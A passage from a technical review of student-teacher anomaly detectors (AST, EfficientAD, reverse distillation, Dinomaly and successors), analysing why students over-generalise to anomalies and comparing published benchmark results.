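Kernel theory limits how large the residual can be. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), a review, explains that the posterior standard deviation at x equals the largest interpolation error at x among all functions of norm 1, where the norm measures how complicated a function is under the kernel. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a closely related bound for a single fixed function. The posterior standard deviation is the typical size of the residual when the target is drawn at random from the matching prior, but for a fixed teacher,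 multiplying it by the teacher's norm gives only an upper bound. This bound helps keep scores low near the training data, but it doesn't guarantee high scores elsewhere.

The same split appears in the two scores of Bergmann and colleagues. With very many wide students, the predictive variance would approach V(x) summed over the descriptor's components, and the regression error would approach the sum of the squared residuals. The variance would then be the same for any teacher, and only the regression error would depend on what the teacher had learned. A scratch changes few pixels, so the damaged patch may remain close to normal patches under the student's kernel, and V(x) may stay small. Detection then depends on whether the scratch changes the teacher's output in a way the student's kernel could not predict from normal examples.

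## When does the student match the teacher on anomalies too?

A student matches the teacher on an anomaly if the rule it learned from normal data also reproduces the teacher's output on that anomaly. In *Asymmetric Student-Teacher Networks for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (AST), Marco Rudolph and colleagues illustrate this over-generalisation with a toy experiment whose inputs are single numbers. Teacher and student each have one hidden layer, and the student learns to match the teacher within a limited normal range. Their outputs stay close outside that range too, so anomalies get low scores. When the student has three hidden layers instead, the outputs diverge outside the range. Rudolph and colleagues conclude that a student tends to extrapolate as its teacher does when the two have similar architectures.

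This could happen with ReLU units. The output of a ReLU network with one input is a series of straight pieces joined at bends. If all the teacher's bends lie inside the normal range, its output is a straight line on each side of that range. A student that has learned the right value and slope at one edge, and has no bends beyond it, will match the teacher at any distance past that edge. A deeper student has more ways to bend where no data constrain it. However, the toy experiment shows only one example of each pairing, and another random start might have given a different result.

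Batzner and colleagues observed that training on more normal images can help the student imitate the teacher on anomalies, which makes detection worse, while too few images leave out information about normal variation. They give no figures for this.

The kernel example from the previous section behaves partly the same way. Adding the training point at 0 to the one at 1 lowers the relative score of the unfamiliar input at 1.5 from 0.22 to 0.15. But it lowers the normal input's score at 0.5 much more, from 0.22 to 0.03, so the two inputs become easier to tell apart. More data harms a detector only if it helps the student more on anomalies than on new normal inputs. This may happen in real networks, but it needs to be measured.

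### A small student that copies too well

At the Large Hadron Collider, protons collide 40 million times per second, and a first filter must keep or discard each collision within about a microsecond. In *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, Abson, Canelli and colleagues (2026) wanted that filter to detect unfamiliar physics. Their teacher is a normalising flow, an invertible network that estimates how probable each input is. They trained it on simulated collisions that follow the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, and it gives improbable collisions a high anomaly score.

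The teacher has about 2.6 million weights, too many for the filter's hardware. The student is an ordinary network with two hidden layers and 7,937 weights. It learns the teacher's score on a logarithmic scale of rarity, where 2 means more unusual than 99% of the training collisions and 3 means more unusual than 99.9%. Both networks train only on Standard Model collisions. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of hypothetical particle that neither network trained on. The last column is the share of collisions producing each particle that the teacher scores higher than 99% of normal collisions.

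| Unseen signal | Teacher | Student | Above 99% of normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark | 86.1% | 86.1% | 13.5% |
| Neutral particle decaying to four leptons | 90.8% | 90.7% | 40.5% |
| Neutral particle decaying to two taus | 74.0% | 74.0% | 11.1% |
| Charged particle decaying to a tau and a neutrino | 89.4% | 89.3% | 20.7% |

The difference between the student's and teacher's outputs clusters around zero for all four signals, although the student is 325 times smaller and has a different architecture. This close match is a success for Abson and colleagues, because they use the student's output as the score, but it would be a problem for a detector that relied on the mismatch between the two networks.

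The student's task was easier than that of a typical detector, though, because it had to match one number per collision and had 2.8 million examples to learn from. Most of the signal collisions also get scores that are common among normal ones (last column). The student's errors still have broader tails on the signals, mostly because its score is too low, so the mismatch carries some information about novelty. Abson and colleagues didn't test how well the mismatch would work as a detector.

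### An invertible teacher

AST also pairs a normalising-flow teacher with an ordinary student, to make their outputs more likely to differ on anomalies. Both networks receive feature maps from a frozen EfficientNet-B5 trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They also receive a code for each position in the image, so that a normal part in the wrong place can count as an anomaly.

The flow consists of four coupling blocks. Each block splits its input channels into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

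y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s₁(x₁)) + t₁(x₁)

y₁ = x₁ ⊙ exp(s₂(y₂)) + t₂(y₂),

where s₁, s₂, t₁ and t₂ are outputs of small networks that also use the position code. Anyone who knows y₁ and y₂ can recover x₁ from the second line and then x₂ from the first, without having to invert the small networks. The paper prints x₂ in place of y₂ in the second line, which seems to be a slip. With s₁ and s₂ equal to zero, t₁(x₁) = x₁ and t₂(x₂) = x₂, both outputs would be x₁ + x₂, and nobody could recover the two halves.

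Write z for the flow's final output at one position and x for its input. Training on normal data minimises the average of

½‖z‖² − log |det(∂z/∂x)|.

The first term pulls the outputs towards zero, and the second prevents the flow from mapping everything there by rewarding it for spreading nearby inputs apart. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the input, up to a constant. Once the flow maps normal features to an approximately standard Gaussian distribution, Rudolph and colleagues freeze it and train the student to match z with the usual squared error.

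Invertibility matters because an ordinary network can give two different inputs the same output. If a feature is −1 on good metal and −5 on a crack, a ReLU turns both into zero. The teacher's output on the crack is then the same as on good metal, and the student will predict it correctly. An invertible teacher always gives different features different outputs.

Invertibility guarantees only that the teacher's output for the crack differs from its output for good metal. The difference may be tiny, or the student may still predict the output for the crack correctly. For example, the function g(x) = x is invertible, and a linear student can copy it perfectly. The guarantee also starts only after EfficientNet-B5, so if that network discards a defect, the flow can't recover it.

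Rudolph and colleagues argue that the mismatch between student and teacher is a more robust anomaly score than the flow's likelihood, because the student can compensate for some of the flow's mistakes. If the flow wrongly assigns a low likelihood to normal parts, the student can still learn the flow's output for them, so these parts still get a low anomaly score.

The experiment used MVTec 3D-AD, a dataset of photographs and depth scans of ten kinds of object. The table gives the average image-level AUROC.

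| Score | Depth only | Photographs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood from the teacher | 82.2% | 69.8% | 90.9% |
| Mismatch, student is an identical flow | 81.8% | 76.0% | 88.9% |
| Mismatch, student is a flow with twice the blocks | 81.8% | 76.7% | 92.7% |
| Mismatch, student is a convolutional network | 83.3% | 88.0% | 93.7% |

The convolutional student does best in every column, but changing the type of network gives a large gain only on photographs. With photographs and depth data together, the deeper flow accounts for 3.8 of the 4.8 points gained over the identical flow. With depth data alone, the whole gain is 1.5 points, and AST's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8.

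The convolutional student is also far larger than the teacher, with 82.6 million weights to the teacher's 3.8 million in the experiments with both kinds of data. A version with one residual block instead of four has 26 million weights and scores 92.8%, about the same as the deeper flow. Some of the gain may therefore come from size rather than architecture. Masking out the background, which the depth scans make possible, matters more than either size or architecture. Without the mask, AST's score falls from 93.7% to 84.0%.

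AST's six-point lead over *Uninformed Students* on MVTec AD is poor evidence that asymmetry helps. AST reached an AUROC of 99.2% (98.9% when Batzner and colleagues reran it), compared with 93.2% for *Uninformed Students*. However, AST also uses larger images, 768 × 768 pixels, and features from a different network, and its published ablations don't include a symmetric pair on this benchmark. An earlier detector from the same group, which used a normalizing flow's likelihood and no student, had already reached 98.7%.

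### Two changes to the loss

Batzner and colleagues wanted to keep the same small, fast architecture for teacher and student, so they changed the training instead. For each training image, EfficientAD computes the squared difference D between the two networks for every channel at every position. With 384 channels on a 64 × 64 grid, that makes about 1.57 million values. The hard feature loss is

L_hard = the mean of all values D ≥ d,

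where d is the 0.999 quantile of D, so only about 1,570 values contribute to each training step.

An ordinary mean gives easy features a large influence. If the 1,570 worst values are all 1 and the rest are 0.001, the rest make up half of the total, even though the student already matches them well. The hard feature loss leaves these small values out. On images of screws, for example, the student soon matches the teacher on the plain background, and training then concentrates on the screws in their various orientations. Every training step can also change the student's outputs on unfamiliar inputs, so avoiding unnecessary training might limit over-generalisation.

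The results depend on how strict the selection is. For the larger version of EfficientAD, the mean AUROC over MVTec AD, VisA and MVTec LOCO is 94.9% with either the ordinary loss or the worst 10% of values. It rises to 95.7% with the worst 1% and peaks at 96.0% with the worst 0.1%. It is still 95.7% with the worst 0.001%, or about 16 values per image.

The second change adds a penalty. At each step, EfficientAD also takes a random ImageNet image P and adds the mean squared output of the student S on that image:

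L = L_hard + (1/(CWH)) Σ S(P)²,

where C, W and H are the number of channels and the width and height of the grid, and the sum runs over all CWH outputs. This pushes the student's outputs towards zero on ordinary photographs. Because EfficientAD standardises the teacher's outputs on normal images, zero is the average normal output. The teacher, which learned from ImageNet, still responds to the content of such photographs, so the two networks should disagree on them. As with the blurred copies of Choi and Chung, the student now gets explicit training on inputs that aren't normal, and the hope is that real anomalies will resemble them in some respect.

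The published ablation also includes the quantile scaling of EfficientAD's two anomaly maps, mentioned earlier. If q₀.₉ and q₀.₉₉₅ are the 0.9 and 0.995 quantiles of a map's values on validation images, each value M becomes

0.1 × (M − q₀.₉) / (q₀.₉₉₅ − q₀.₉).

With quantiles of 0.2 and 0.5, a value of 2 would become 0.6. This step prevents noise in one map from hiding a defect in the other, but it is unrelated to over-generalisation.

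The table shows results for the smaller version of EfficientAD as the changes are added one at a time. The figures are again means over three benchmarks, so the 93.2% in the first row is unrelated to the same figure for *Uninformed Students* on MVTec AD.

| Version | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maps scaled by mean and standard deviation | 93.2% | |
| Maps scaled by quantiles | 94.0% | 0.8 |
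| With hard feature loss | 95.0% | 1.0 |
| With ImageNet penalty | 95.4% | 0.4 |

Removing only the hard feature loss from the full version lowers the AUROC by 0.7 points, and removing only the penalty lowers it by 0.4. These differences are small but well above the standard deviation between runs, which is 0.06.

We can't tell from the ablation whether the student imitates the teacher less on anomalies, because AUROC also rises when normal images get lower scores. Batzner and colleagues credit the hard feature loss with avoiding stray high scores on normal images. The penalty targets unfamiliar inputs more directly but brings the smaller gain. A plot of the mismatch on defects alone, with and without each loss, would have answered the question.

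### Is a shared architecture to blame?

The theory for random references seems to contradict the diagnosis by Rudolph and colleagues. Zanger and colleagues assume that student and target have the same architecture, and they still find a mismatch wherever an ensemble of such networks would disagree. Independent starting weights are enough to produce this mismatch. If the student started with the target's weights, the mismatch would be zero for every input, both before and after training.

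Many working detectors also use identical architectures for the teacher and student, including *Uninformed Students*, feature pyramid matching and EfficientAD. *Financial Anomaly Detection for the Canadian Market* (2026) describes a method for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. Its teacher and student are separate random networks with the same architecture. The score adds the mismatch between their outputs for the whole graph to a weighted average of the mismatches at the nodes.

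Giving the student a different architecture from the teacher does not always help. Rudolph and colleagues got their best results with a student much larger than the teacher, while Salehi and colleagues did better with a smaller one. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that a predictor with fewer layers than its target had spoiled an earlier test of random network distillation. The physics student copied its teacher closely despite having a different design.

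In the infinite-width theory, the teacher's architecture affects the score only through how its random outputs vary from input to input. In the earlier example with one training point, if each network's initial output has a variance of 1 and the architectures match, the expected score is 0.44 at distance 0.5 from the training point and 1.96 at distance 2. If the teacher's outputs vary over half the student's distance scale, the scores become 0.93 and 2.00, which separates the two inputs less clearly. If they vary over twice the student's scale, the scores are 0.29 and 1.84, which separates them more clearly. On this calculation, a mismatch in architecture can help or hurt, depending on its direction.

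The theory and the toy experiment could still both be right, because they describe different conditions. The theory assumes infinitely wide networks, which, unlike real ones, don't learn new features. A real student with the teacher's architecture may learn features much like the teacher's, and then it will also extrapolate like the teacher. This seems the most plausible way a shared architecture could hurt detection, and the kernel equations exclude it.

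The theory averages over random targets, so it also gives no guarantee for a single pretrained teacher. Rudolph and colleagues note that defective products resemble good ones, so a student trained on good products may closely match the teacher on defective ones too, whatever the student's architecture, and give them low anomaly scores.

Jiang, Cao and Shen (2025), in *A Masked Reverse Knowledge Distillation Method Incorporating Global and Local Information*, likewise associate over-generalisation with anomalies that deviate only slightly from normal data, but they blame the training task. In the detectors they criticise, the student must output the same features it receives, so it can learn to replicate fine texture piece by piece, and a defect's fine texture often resembles that of a good surface. They instead train the student to restore normal features from damaged ones. *Collaborative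 Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) warns that even this student may over-generalise.

A shared architecture probably makes it easier for some students to copy their teachers, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the general cause of matching on anomalies. A better test would vary the student's architecture while keeping the number of weights fixed, and would use both random and pretrained teachers. AST's ablation comes closest to this for trained teachers, but it doesn't keep the number of weights fixed.

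### Starting the student from scratch

*MADJEPA* (Stoian, Croitoru and colleagues, 2026), a detector for medical images, relies on the student's starting weights instead. Its teacher is a 12-layer transformer trained first on a very large collection of natural images and then on healthy scans. In the second stage, the teacher provides the features that another network must predict for hidden parts of a scan. Stoian and colleagues worry that such a broadly trained network may represent anomalies too well, so they add a six-layer student that starts from random weights and learns to match the teacher's features on healthy scans only. They hypothesize that the student will diverge from the teacher on anomalies because it has not previously learned to represent them.

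Bergmann, Wang, Batzner and their colleagues had already used random starting weights. Stoian and colleagues' contribution is to combine the student–teacher discrepancy with two other scores, one based on the error in predicting hidden regions and one from a classifier trained to recognise artificial lesions. The table gives the image-level AUROC for each score alone and for all three together.

| Images | Hidden regions | Student–teacher | Classifier | All three |
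|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 89.3% | 82.3% | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| Liver CT | 83.7% | 63.0% | 71.0% | 84.2% |
| Retina (RESC) | 65.0% | 85.5% | 82.1% | 88.3% |
| Retina (OCT2017) | 71.1% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 96.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 81.4% | 83.5% | 69.4% | 84.6% |
| Tissue slides | 72.5% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 82.0% |

The student–teacher mismatch is the best single score on four of the six datasets, and the other two scores add little to it on chest X-rays and tissue slides. It is the weakest of the three on liver scans. The combined score also depends on settings that Stoian and colleagues tuned on validation images, some of which contain anomalies, so it doesn't learn from normal data alone.

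These results support using the mismatch, but they don't isolate the effect of starting the student from random weights. The table has no row for the full detector without the student, and neither the table nor the other published ablations compare a random student with a pretrained one, or six layers with twelve. Wu and colleagues did compare random and pretrained starting weights in a language-model experiment, and random ones worked better. But their score was not a discrepancy between two networks, so that comparison is still missing for discrepancy scores.

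## Does it help to make the student reconstruct the teacher's features?

Most of the students described so far receive the same image as their teacher. In *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, Deng and Li (2022) gave the student only a compressed form of the teacher's features and had it reconstruct the originals. They hoped the compression would remove defects, so that the student would output features of a normal surface where the teacher's features show a crack. This method, called reverse distillation, also gives the two networks different structures, since the teacher turns an image into smaller and smaller grids of vectors, while the student expands a small grid into larger ones.

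### Down through the teacher, up through the student

The teacher is WideResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, also trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It turns a 256 × 256 pixel image into grids of 64 × 64, 32 × 32 and 16 × 16 vectors. A trainable bottleneck shrinks the two larger grids to the size of the smallest, mixes all three and compresses the result into an 8 × 8 grid called the code. The student is a decoder with roughly the teacher's layout in reverse. It rebuilds the grids from deepest to shallowest, starting with the 16 × 16 grid and ending with the 64 × 64 one.

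As in feature pyramid matching, the mismatch at each position is the cosine distance between the two networks' vectors, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The bottleneck and the student train together on normal images to minimise this distance at all three levels. For a new image, the detector enlarges the three mismatch maps to the size of the image, adds them and blurs the sum slightly to remove noise. The highest value in the blurred map is the score of the whole image.

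### Why would compression remove a defect?

Deng and Li treat an anomaly's features as a normal pattern plus a disturbance. They expect the code to drop the disturbance, because the code only has to describe normal patterns.

Suppose the teacher outputs two numbers at each position, and they are always equal on normal products, as in (2, 2) or (3, 3). The student then needs only a one-number code, their average, which it outputs twice. If a scratch changes the teacher's output to (2, 0), the code is 1 and the student outputs (1, 1). The cosine distance between (2, 0) and (1, 1) is 0.29, compared with 0 on normal products, so the scratch is detectable. But if the code has room for two numbers, the student can copy both, and the distance is 0 for the scratch as well.

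The code contains about 131,000 numbers, 14 times fewer than the 1.84 million or so in the teacher's three grids. But the image itself has only about 197,000 colour values, so the code is two-thirds as large as the image, and its size alone doesn't guarantee that information about a scratch will be lost.

Deng and Li tested the bottleneck on MVTec AD. When the student received its code from the last block of the pretrained network, image-level AUROC was 96.0%. Training that block on normal images raised it to 97.9%, and merging the features of all three levels raised it to 98.5%. AU-PRO rose from 91.2% to 92.4% and then 93.9%. These results support training the bottleneck, but they don't show whether compression helps, because the pretrained and trained blocks have the same design and produce codes of the same size. Merging the levels even gives the student more information about fine detail.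 Part of the improvement may therefore come from rebuilding normal surfaces more accurately, which lowers their anomaly scores.

Students that reconstruct the teacher's features seem to detect defects better than students that receive the image, by about one to two and a half percentage points in two comparisons. The first compares reverse distillation, which reconstructs the features, with feature pyramid matching, which gives the student the image. With ResNet-18 as the teacher and the same three levels, reverse distillation reached an AUROC of 97.9%, compared with 95.5% for feature pyramid matching. Its AU-PRO was slightly lower, at 91.2% compared with 92.1%, and the two methods also merge their maps differently. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *Remembering Normality*, with WideResNet50 as the teacher. The student that reconstructed the features reached 98.4%,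 and the one that received the image reached 97.5%.

### What stops the defect from getting through?

The student's only input comes from the teacher's features, which contain the defect. Deng and Li left out the skip paths that many reconstruction networks use to carry fine detail directly from encoder to decoder, because these would leak anomalies to the student. In *Revisiting Reverse Distillation for Anomaly Detection* (2023), Tien, Nguyen and colleagues objected that the bottleneck can also leak anomalies, since its training doesn't explicitly require it to discard abnormal information.

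RD++ inserts small trainable networks (projection layers) between the teacher and the bottleneck. It also makes a damaged copy of each training image by adding a patch of simplex noise, a smooth random texture. Three additional losses train the projection layers. A compactness loss pulls the projected features of different normal images together, using a measure of how much effort it takes to turn one distribution into another. A contrast loss pushes these features away from the teacher's features for damaged images. A restoration loss makes the projected features of a damaged image match those of the clean original, which directly addresses the leak.

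| Training on MVTec AD | AUROC | AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 98.46% | 93.93% |
| With compactness loss | 99.33% | 94.95% |
| With compactness and contrast losses | 99.33% | 95.00% |
| With all three losses | 99.44% | 94.99% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes with the compactness loss, which uses no damaged images, though some of it may be due to the extra layers. The restoration loss adds only 0.11 points of AUROC, and it helped at only one of the five noise strengths that Tien and colleagues tried. At the other four, the full method scored between 98.98% and 99.26%, below the version with the compactness loss alone.

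Tien and colleagues also measured the squared distances between the codes of abnormal and normal images. The variance of these distances was 2.235 for reverse distillation and 0.239 for RD++. They interpret the lower variance as better suppression of anomalies. But RD++ also places the codes of normal images closer together. Dividing every number in every code by 1.75 would reduce the variance just as much without removing any information about defects, so this measurement doesn't show whether the leak got smaller.

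### A memory of normal features

Gu and colleagues blame "normality forgetting", in which the student fails to output normal features consistently. They describe two symptoms. The student reconstructs some anomalies too well, such as a cable missing one of its three wires, and reconstructs some harmless details badly, such as dust on a zipper, although similar dust appears in the training images.

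Their remedy, MemKD, adds a memory to each of the student's three stages. Each memory has 50 pairs of vectors, a key and a value. At every position, the student's feature q is compared with all the keys, and the memory returns a weighted average of the values:

r = Σ w_l v_l, where w_l is proportional to exp(cos(q, k_l)).

Each training step draws 16 random normal images and trains the memory to rebuild the teacher's features for them, so that the values fill with normal content. Another loss keeps keys and values different from one another. Since r is an average of stored values, it can't reproduce a defect that no mixture of them resembles. The mixture is also broad, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, which limits any single value to at most 13% of the weight.

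But the next stage of the student receives both q and r, so the memory adds normal features without blocking the abnormal ones. Whether the student uses the normal features has to be tested by experiment.

On MVTec AD, adding a memory raised the AUROC from 98.4% to 98.7% without the loss that fills it with normal features, to 99.1% with that loss but without the one that separates keys from values, and to 99.6% with both. The size of the gain is uncertain, because Gu and colleagues also report 98.9% for a version with no memory items. The benefit isn't specific to reconstruction, since the memory also raised the AUROC of the student that receives the image by the same 1.2 points, from 97.5% to 98.7%.

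There is less evidence for "forgetting". Gu and colleagues show a few example images and, for cables and toothbrushes, measure how far features lie from the average normal feature. The memory reduces this distance for normal images, and reduces it more for anomalous ones. This suggests that the memory makes anomalous features look more normal, as intended. It doesn't show that the student learned the normal patterns and then lost them. Showing that would require tracking the student through training.

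### Why is one model for many products harder?

The results above come from training a separate detector for each product. A factory with hundreds of products would have to store and maintain hundreds of models, so researchers have increasingly turned to the multi-class setting, where one model learns the normal images of all products. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dinomaly* that this variety of normal patterns makes the student more likely to generalise to patterns it has never seen. In the extreme case, called "identity mapping", the student passes its input through, including any defects.

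To see why, suppose that the detector in the two-number example must also inspect a second product, whose normal features are always opposite, as in (2, −2) or (3, −3). One number can't describe both products, so the code now needs two. A linear student that rebuilds both products perfectly will then rebuild every pair of numbers, including the scratch (2, 0), which is the sum of (1, 1) from one product and (1, −1) from the other. A larger code merely allowed the student to copy defects when there was one product, but with two, a linear student has to copy them if it rebuilds both products perfectly. A neural network could still learn to treat the products separately, but training on normal images doesn't require it to.

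In practice, the loss is large. In the multi-class setting, the AUROC of reverse distillation falls from 98.5% to 94.6% on MVTec AD and from 96.0% to 92.4% on VisA. On Real-IAD, which has 30 types of object photographed from five angles, it falls from 87.1% to 82.4%.

### Better teacher or better student?

Dinomaly is a reverse-distillation detector with a much stronger teacher, DINOv2. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned general image features from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector, called a patch token. It also has a class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. Dinomaly adds up the patch features from eight of DINOv2's middle layers, passes them through a small bottleneck and rebuilds them with an eight-layer transformer.

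In the multi-class setting, Dinomaly reaches 99.6% on MVTec AD, five points more than the original reverse distillation. In *Generalist Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Distillation to Two Heterogeneous Student Networks* (2025), Hangil Park and colleagues ran reverse distillation with DINOv2 as its teacher, which helps show how much of the gain comes from the teacher. The table gives multi-class AUROC. For CIFAR-10, half of the object classes count as normal and half as anomalies.

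| Detector | Teacher | MVTec AD | MVTec LOCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | WideResNet50 | 94.6% | 73.7% | 47.7% |
| Reverse distillation | DINOv2 | 98.4% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Dinomaly | DINOv2 | 99.6% | 82.0% | 71.5% |
| Two students | DINOv2 | 99.7% | 86.1% | 97.8% |

On MVTec AD, the change of teacher accounts for 3.8 of the 5.0 points that Dinomaly gains, and the design of the student accounts for the other 1.2. Those 1.2 points matter more than they seem to. The new teacher reduces the share of wrongly ranked anomaly–normal pairs from 5.4% to 1.6%, and Dinomaly's student reduces it to 0.4%, so each removes about 70% of the remaining errors or slightly more. On MVTec LOCO, which includes logical anomalies, almost all of the gain comes from the teacher. On CIFAR-10, Dinomaly does worse than plain reverse distillation with the same teacher.

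Larger images don't explain Dinomaly's lead. Guo and colleagues found that reverse distillation with WideResNet50 dropped to 91.9% when they enlarged its images to 384 × 384 pixels, while Dinomaly still reached 99.6% with 280 × 280 images.

### Making the student worse at copying

Dinomaly changes the student in four ways, all intended to make copying harder.

The bottleneck uses dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations (20% by default) to zero during training. The student must fill the gaps from the remaining activations, so it has to learn which features normally occur together. A defect disrupts these combinations, and the student should replace it with more normal features. Unlike the noise patches of RD++, dropout doesn't require designing artificial defects.

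The decoder also uses linear attention. Attention updates each position in the image with information from the others, weighted by similarity. In the standard form, softmax attention, the weights grow exponentially with similarity, so a position can give most of the weight to itself and copy its own content. Linear attention leaves out the exponential and spreads the weights across the image. This is usually a weakness, but here it makes the student rely on the area around a defect when it rebuilds the defective position.

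The remaining two changes loosen the training target. Dinomaly compares teacher and student on two groups of four layers each, so the student doesn't have to match every layer separately. The loss also cuts the influence of positions to a tenth when the student already reconstructs them well, much as EfficientAD's hard feature loss ignores easy values.

Guo and colleagues tested the changes on MVTec AD, with DINOv2 as the teacher throughout.

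| Changes to the student | AUROC | AU-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.41% | 92.95% |
| Dropout | 99.06% | 93.71% |
| Linear attention | 98.54% | 93.09% |
| Grouped layers | 98.35% | 92.60% |
| Reduced weight for easy positions | 99.03% | 93.34% |
| Dropout and grouped layers | 99.50% | 94.23% |
| All four | 99.60% | 94.79% |

Dropout and the reduced weight for easy positions each help on their own. Grouping the layers helps only when combined with dropout. Guo and colleagues suggest that without dropout's noise, the looser target that grouping creates makes reconstruction too easy. Linear attention makes little difference by itself, so the argument for it has only modest support.

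With these changes, Dinomaly scores almost as high with one model for all products as with a separate model for each on MVTec AD (99.6% compared with 99.7%) and VisA (98.7% compared with 98.9%). On Real-IAD, the single model still scores 2.7 points lower (89.3% compared with 92.0%).

Bare metal is normal on a nut but not on a cable that should have insulation, so even a student that can't copy may reconstruct it correctly on the cable if it was trained on both products. The successor method in *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the class token from the features of every patch. Suppose the bare-metal patch has the features (1, 0), and the class token is (1, 1) for the nut and (0, 1) for the cable. Subtraction gives (0, −1) on the nut and (1, −1) on the cable, so the student can learn that only the first is normal. Guo and colleagues also offer another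 explanation of why dropout helps. To preserve normal patterns despite dropout, the student's code must store them redundantly. Training gives it no reason to store anomalies that way, so they should get lost more easily.

### Two students for two kinds of anomaly

A student that reconstructs patches can miss an unfamiliar object whose individual patches look ordinary, as Dinomaly's poor result on CIFAR-10 shows. Park and colleagues therefore combine a Dinomaly-style decoder with a second student that receives the image itself. This encoder student has the teacher's architecture but starts from random weights, and it learns to match only the teacher's class token at each layer. Park and colleagues argue that it is less likely to learn to copy the teacher on unfamiliar images too, because it has one vector per layer to imitate instead of hundreds of patch vectors.

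If a is the squared distance between the teacher's and encoder student's final class tokens, and b is the decoder's mismatch, the combined score is

[eᵃ / (1 + eᵃ)] × [eᵇ / (1 + eᵇ)].

Park and colleagues interpret this as the probability of an anomaly. But neither a nor b can be negative, so the score is 0.25 even when both students match the teacher perfectly. It can still rank images, but its values can't be used as probabilities.

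| Students used | MVTec AD | MVTec LOCO | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 96.58% | 79.23% | 97.71% |
| Decoder | 99.64% | 82.51% | 71.02% |
| Both, scores added | 99.73% | 85.65% | 97.90% |
| Both, combined as above | 99.66% | 86.10% | 97.80% |

On MVTec AD and CIFAR-10, the pair does about as well as the better student alone, so its advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which kind of anomaly to expect. It clearly beats both students only on MVTec LOCO, probably because that benchmark mixes damaged parts with forbidden arrangements. Adding the two scores works about as well as the special formula. The teacher is the same in every row, so these differences come from the students.

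### Training the student to repair

*Collaborative Reconstruction and Repair for Multi-class Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) returns to artificial defects. Its detector, CRR, keeps Dinomaly's teacher, image size and grouped layers, which makes the two easy to compare. For every normal image, CRR creates a damaged copy. The student must output the teacher's features for the clean image in both cases:

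L = D(teacher on clean, student on clean) + D(teacher on clean, student on damaged),

where D is the cosine distance summed over the two groups of layers. Copying is no longer a good solution, because it would reproduce the artificial damage. Qishan Wang and colleagues also considered training the student merely to differ from the teacher on damaged regions, but in preliminary experiments repair worked better. They suggest that the clean features give the student a stable target, whereas there are many ways to be different.

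CRR also blanks out random positions in the teacher's features before they reach the bottleneck. It trains a separate segmentation network to mark the artificial defects from the similarity between the student's and teacher's features. The anomaly map weights the student–teacher mismatch by 0.7 and the segmentation network's output by 0.3, so CRR's score is not purely a student–teacher discrepancy.

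On Real-IAD, repair training alone raises the AUROC from Dinomaly's 89.33% to 90.98%, and the full method reaches 91.32%, so most of the gain in detection comes from the student. For localisation, repair alone lowers the area under the pixel-level precision–recall curve from 0.428 to 0.393, although it raises AU-PRO by a point. The segmentation network without repair also lowers the area, to 0.391. The two improve it only when combined, raising it to 0.513, and the full method reaches 0.540.

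The table compares the methods in the multi-class setting. All except the original reverse distillation use DINOv2 teachers.

| Detector | MVTec AD | VisA | Real-IAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse distillation | 94.6% | 92.4% | 82.4% |
| Dinomaly | 99.6% | 98.7% | 89.3% |
| Two students | 99.7% | 98.8% | 88.7% |
| CRR | 99.7% | 99.2% | 91.3% |
| Dinomaly2 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 92.1% |

Recent methods score almost the same on MVTec AD, and differences of 0.1 points there mean little. Real-IAD and HSS-IAD leave more room for methods to differ. HSS-IAD covers real industrial parts such as steel sheets and engine castings. Qishan Wang and colleagues report an AUROC on HSS-IAD of 80.4% for CRR, 77.7% for Dinomaly and 69.2% for reverse distillation. Dinomaly's AU-PRO is 54.8%, lower than the 58.1% of reverse distillation, the older method it was designed to improve on.

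## Which anomalies escape because of the teacher?

An anomaly can get a low score even if the student has learned only normal data, because the teacher may give it nearly the same features as a normal input. Let x be a picture of a good part and x′ the same picture with a defect. By the triangle inequality,

‖f(x′) − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ + ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

The middle term is small because the student matches the teacher on good parts. If g(x′) ≈ g(x) and f(x′) ≈ f(x), the other two terms are also small, and so is the score. In over-generalisation, by contrast, the defect changes the teacher's output g, and the student's output changes with it.

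Suppose the teacher outputs 2.0 on good metal and 2.1 on a crack, and the student outputs 2.0 on both, as it should. The crack then scores only 0.01, which ordinary variation among good parts could easily hide. If the teacher instead output 5.0 on the crack, the score would be 9 with the same student.

An insensitive teacher doesn't always cause a miss. If the student receives the image, its output may change in response to the crack even though the teacher's doesn't, which is why the error in predicting a constant can serve as a novelty bonus. This can't happen in reverse distillation, because the student's only input is the teacher's features. If those features are identical for x and x′, the scores are identical too.

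### What should the teacher have learned?

Mai, Davies and Griffin (2021), in *Brittle Features May Help Anomaly Detection*, kept the detector the same and varied the teacher's pretraining. The four datasets were cats and dogs, with one of the two as normal; CIFAR-10; apple leaves, with diseased leaves as anomalies; and X-rays of parcels, with those containing a firearm, sometimes in pieces, as anomalies. Some teachers had learned to classify other images, and others, called RotNets, to recognise whether an image was upright or turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The table gives the AUROC, using the best available classification teacher for each dataset.

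| Teacher's training | Cats and dogs | CIFAR-10 | Leaves | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 50.9% | 55.5% | 42.5% | 73.6% |
| Classifying other images | 82.0% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 76.4% |
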